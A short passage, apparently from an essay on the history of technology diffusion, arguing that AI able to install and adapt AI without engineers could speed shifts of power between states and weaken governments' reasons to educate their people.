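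In his cases, spreading a technology took decades because someone had to train the engineers and each factory had to work out how to use the machines. As long as AI spreads in this way, governments that want to be powerful will need an educated workforce, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and gives workers bargaining power. If AI systems could install and adapt AI in place of engineers, power could shift between states much faster, and governments would lose one of their main reasons to educate their people.
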